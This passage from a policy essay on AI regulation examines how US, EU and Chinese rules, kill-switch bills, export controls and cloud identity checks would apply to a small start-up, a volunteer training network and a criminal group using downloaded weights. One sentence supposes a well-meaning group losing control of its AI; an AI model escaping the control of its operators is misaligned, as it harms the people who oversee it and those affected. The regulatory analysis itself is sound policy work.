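The proposals in Congress could still affect particular releases. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which would require a new risk assessment but not permission. If the MONITOR Act treats publishing weights as a release, officials could refuse to approve the publication. Congress could thus let the government stop the release of a dangerous model's weights without banning open weights in general. That seems better than a general ban, since most open-weight models are harmless, but it would give officials the kind of discretion Thierer fears.

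The EU excuses developers of free and open models from some paperwork, unless a model poses systemic risk.

American law has much less influence over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The United States could fine them for breaking its rules but might struggle to collect the money. China's own rules for its developers therefore matter a great deal.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but they don't cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which would close part of that gap. The announcement is still only a plan, and its effect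 on hidden groups outside China will depend largely on whether the new law limits the publication of model weights.

### A start-up below the thresholds

If an American start-up spent $10 million on computing to train a model, about the most that Mirendil could have spent, it could buy roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the prices used earlier. That is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Neither SB 53 nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require anything of the company.

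If the start-up sold its model in Europe, it would have to meet the EU's basic duties. Officials would then know the model existed and could investigate if scientists raised concerns. If the start-up used the model only in its American office, it would probably not have to tell any government about it.

Legislators have left small developers out on purpose. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), praised the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a "handful of companies". This spares thousands of harmless firms the cost of compliance, but a small model with one dangerous skill may go unnoticed. The revoked 2023 order addressed this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A lower threshold for the riskiest subjects would cover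 more of the dangerous start-ups without burdening everyone else.

For now, ordinary law is the main constraint on the start-up. People it harms can sue it, and its employees can warn the authorities. The company also has a registered address, so officials could find it if they became worried.

### A volunteer network in several countries

Volunteers trained Covenant-72B together over the internet, using about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under EU law, it probably counts as a general-purpose model but falls well below the threshold for systemic risk. The largest decentralised training runs might reach that threshold in 2027.

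Regulators would then need someone to hold responsible. Under Commission guidance, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the group's coordinator. This works for a network like Covenant's, whose organisers publish under their own names. A network with no coordinator, or an anonymous one, would be much harder to regulate. The Commission could order it to withdraw a model, but the order would have little effect if nobody had the authority to carry it out and contributors in ten countries already had copies.

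American law has a similar gap. The higher tiers of the July FRONTIER Act would never apply to a volunteer network with no revenue, however much computing it used. The network would count as a frontier developer only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times as much as Covenant-72B took.

Criminal law is little help either, since volunteers who train a model together are usually doing nothing illegal. Officials would have more success acting through the companies the network relies on, which would rent chips to many contributors and host the published code and weights. A government could order those companies to stop serving a dangerous project if a law justified the order. The network could move to companies abroad, but it would probably lose some contributors and speed.

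### A criminal group with a downloaded model

A criminal group that downloads a model and runs it on 16 chips escapes almost every AI law discussed here, because it has trained nothing, sells nothing and has no reason to report itself. Modest further training wouldn't change this in Europe. Guidance there generally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and adapting a model can take less than a thousandth of that compute.

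Powers over the original developer come too late once a criminal has a copy of the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A company could do this to a model on its own servers, but not to a copy on a criminal's computer. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft also fits this case badly, because it concerns unintended actions, and a model that helps a criminal as instructed is not taking one.

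Ordinary criminal law fits much better. Hacking, fraud and extortion are crimes with or without AI. American law also makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to conspire to do so, so the police can act before an attack. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every country to prohibit non-state groups from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Japan had no law of this kind when its police were investigating Aum.

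Those laws depend on intent or harm, so they do little about a group that means well but loses control of its AI. In most places, it is legal to experiment carelessly with a downloaded model. A law specific to AI would add something to criminal law in such cases.

Export controls make it harder to buy powerful chips in some countries, but they don't restrict weights that anyone can download, since American export rules generally exempt published software. They also fail when sellers don't know where their chips end up. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known that a customer, Megaspeed, was diverting Nvidia chips to China. If thousands of chips can be diverted, export controls are unlikely to stop a rich gang from getting 16 chips.

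Cloud companies are better placed to notice a criminal group because they take its payments and control the machines it rents. Rules for cloud companies, unlike rules for developers, therefore don't depend on the group reporting itself. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with dangerous capabilities. A U.S. Senate bill introduced later that year would have put cloud services and advanced chips under the same federal office as frontier models.

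Identity checks would mainly help the police trace a group they already suspected. Plenty of ordinary businesses rent 16 chips, so the rental would not stand out. A duty to report only large training runs would miss the group. A rich gang could also avoid the cloud companies by buying the chips, but the police could then find and seize them.
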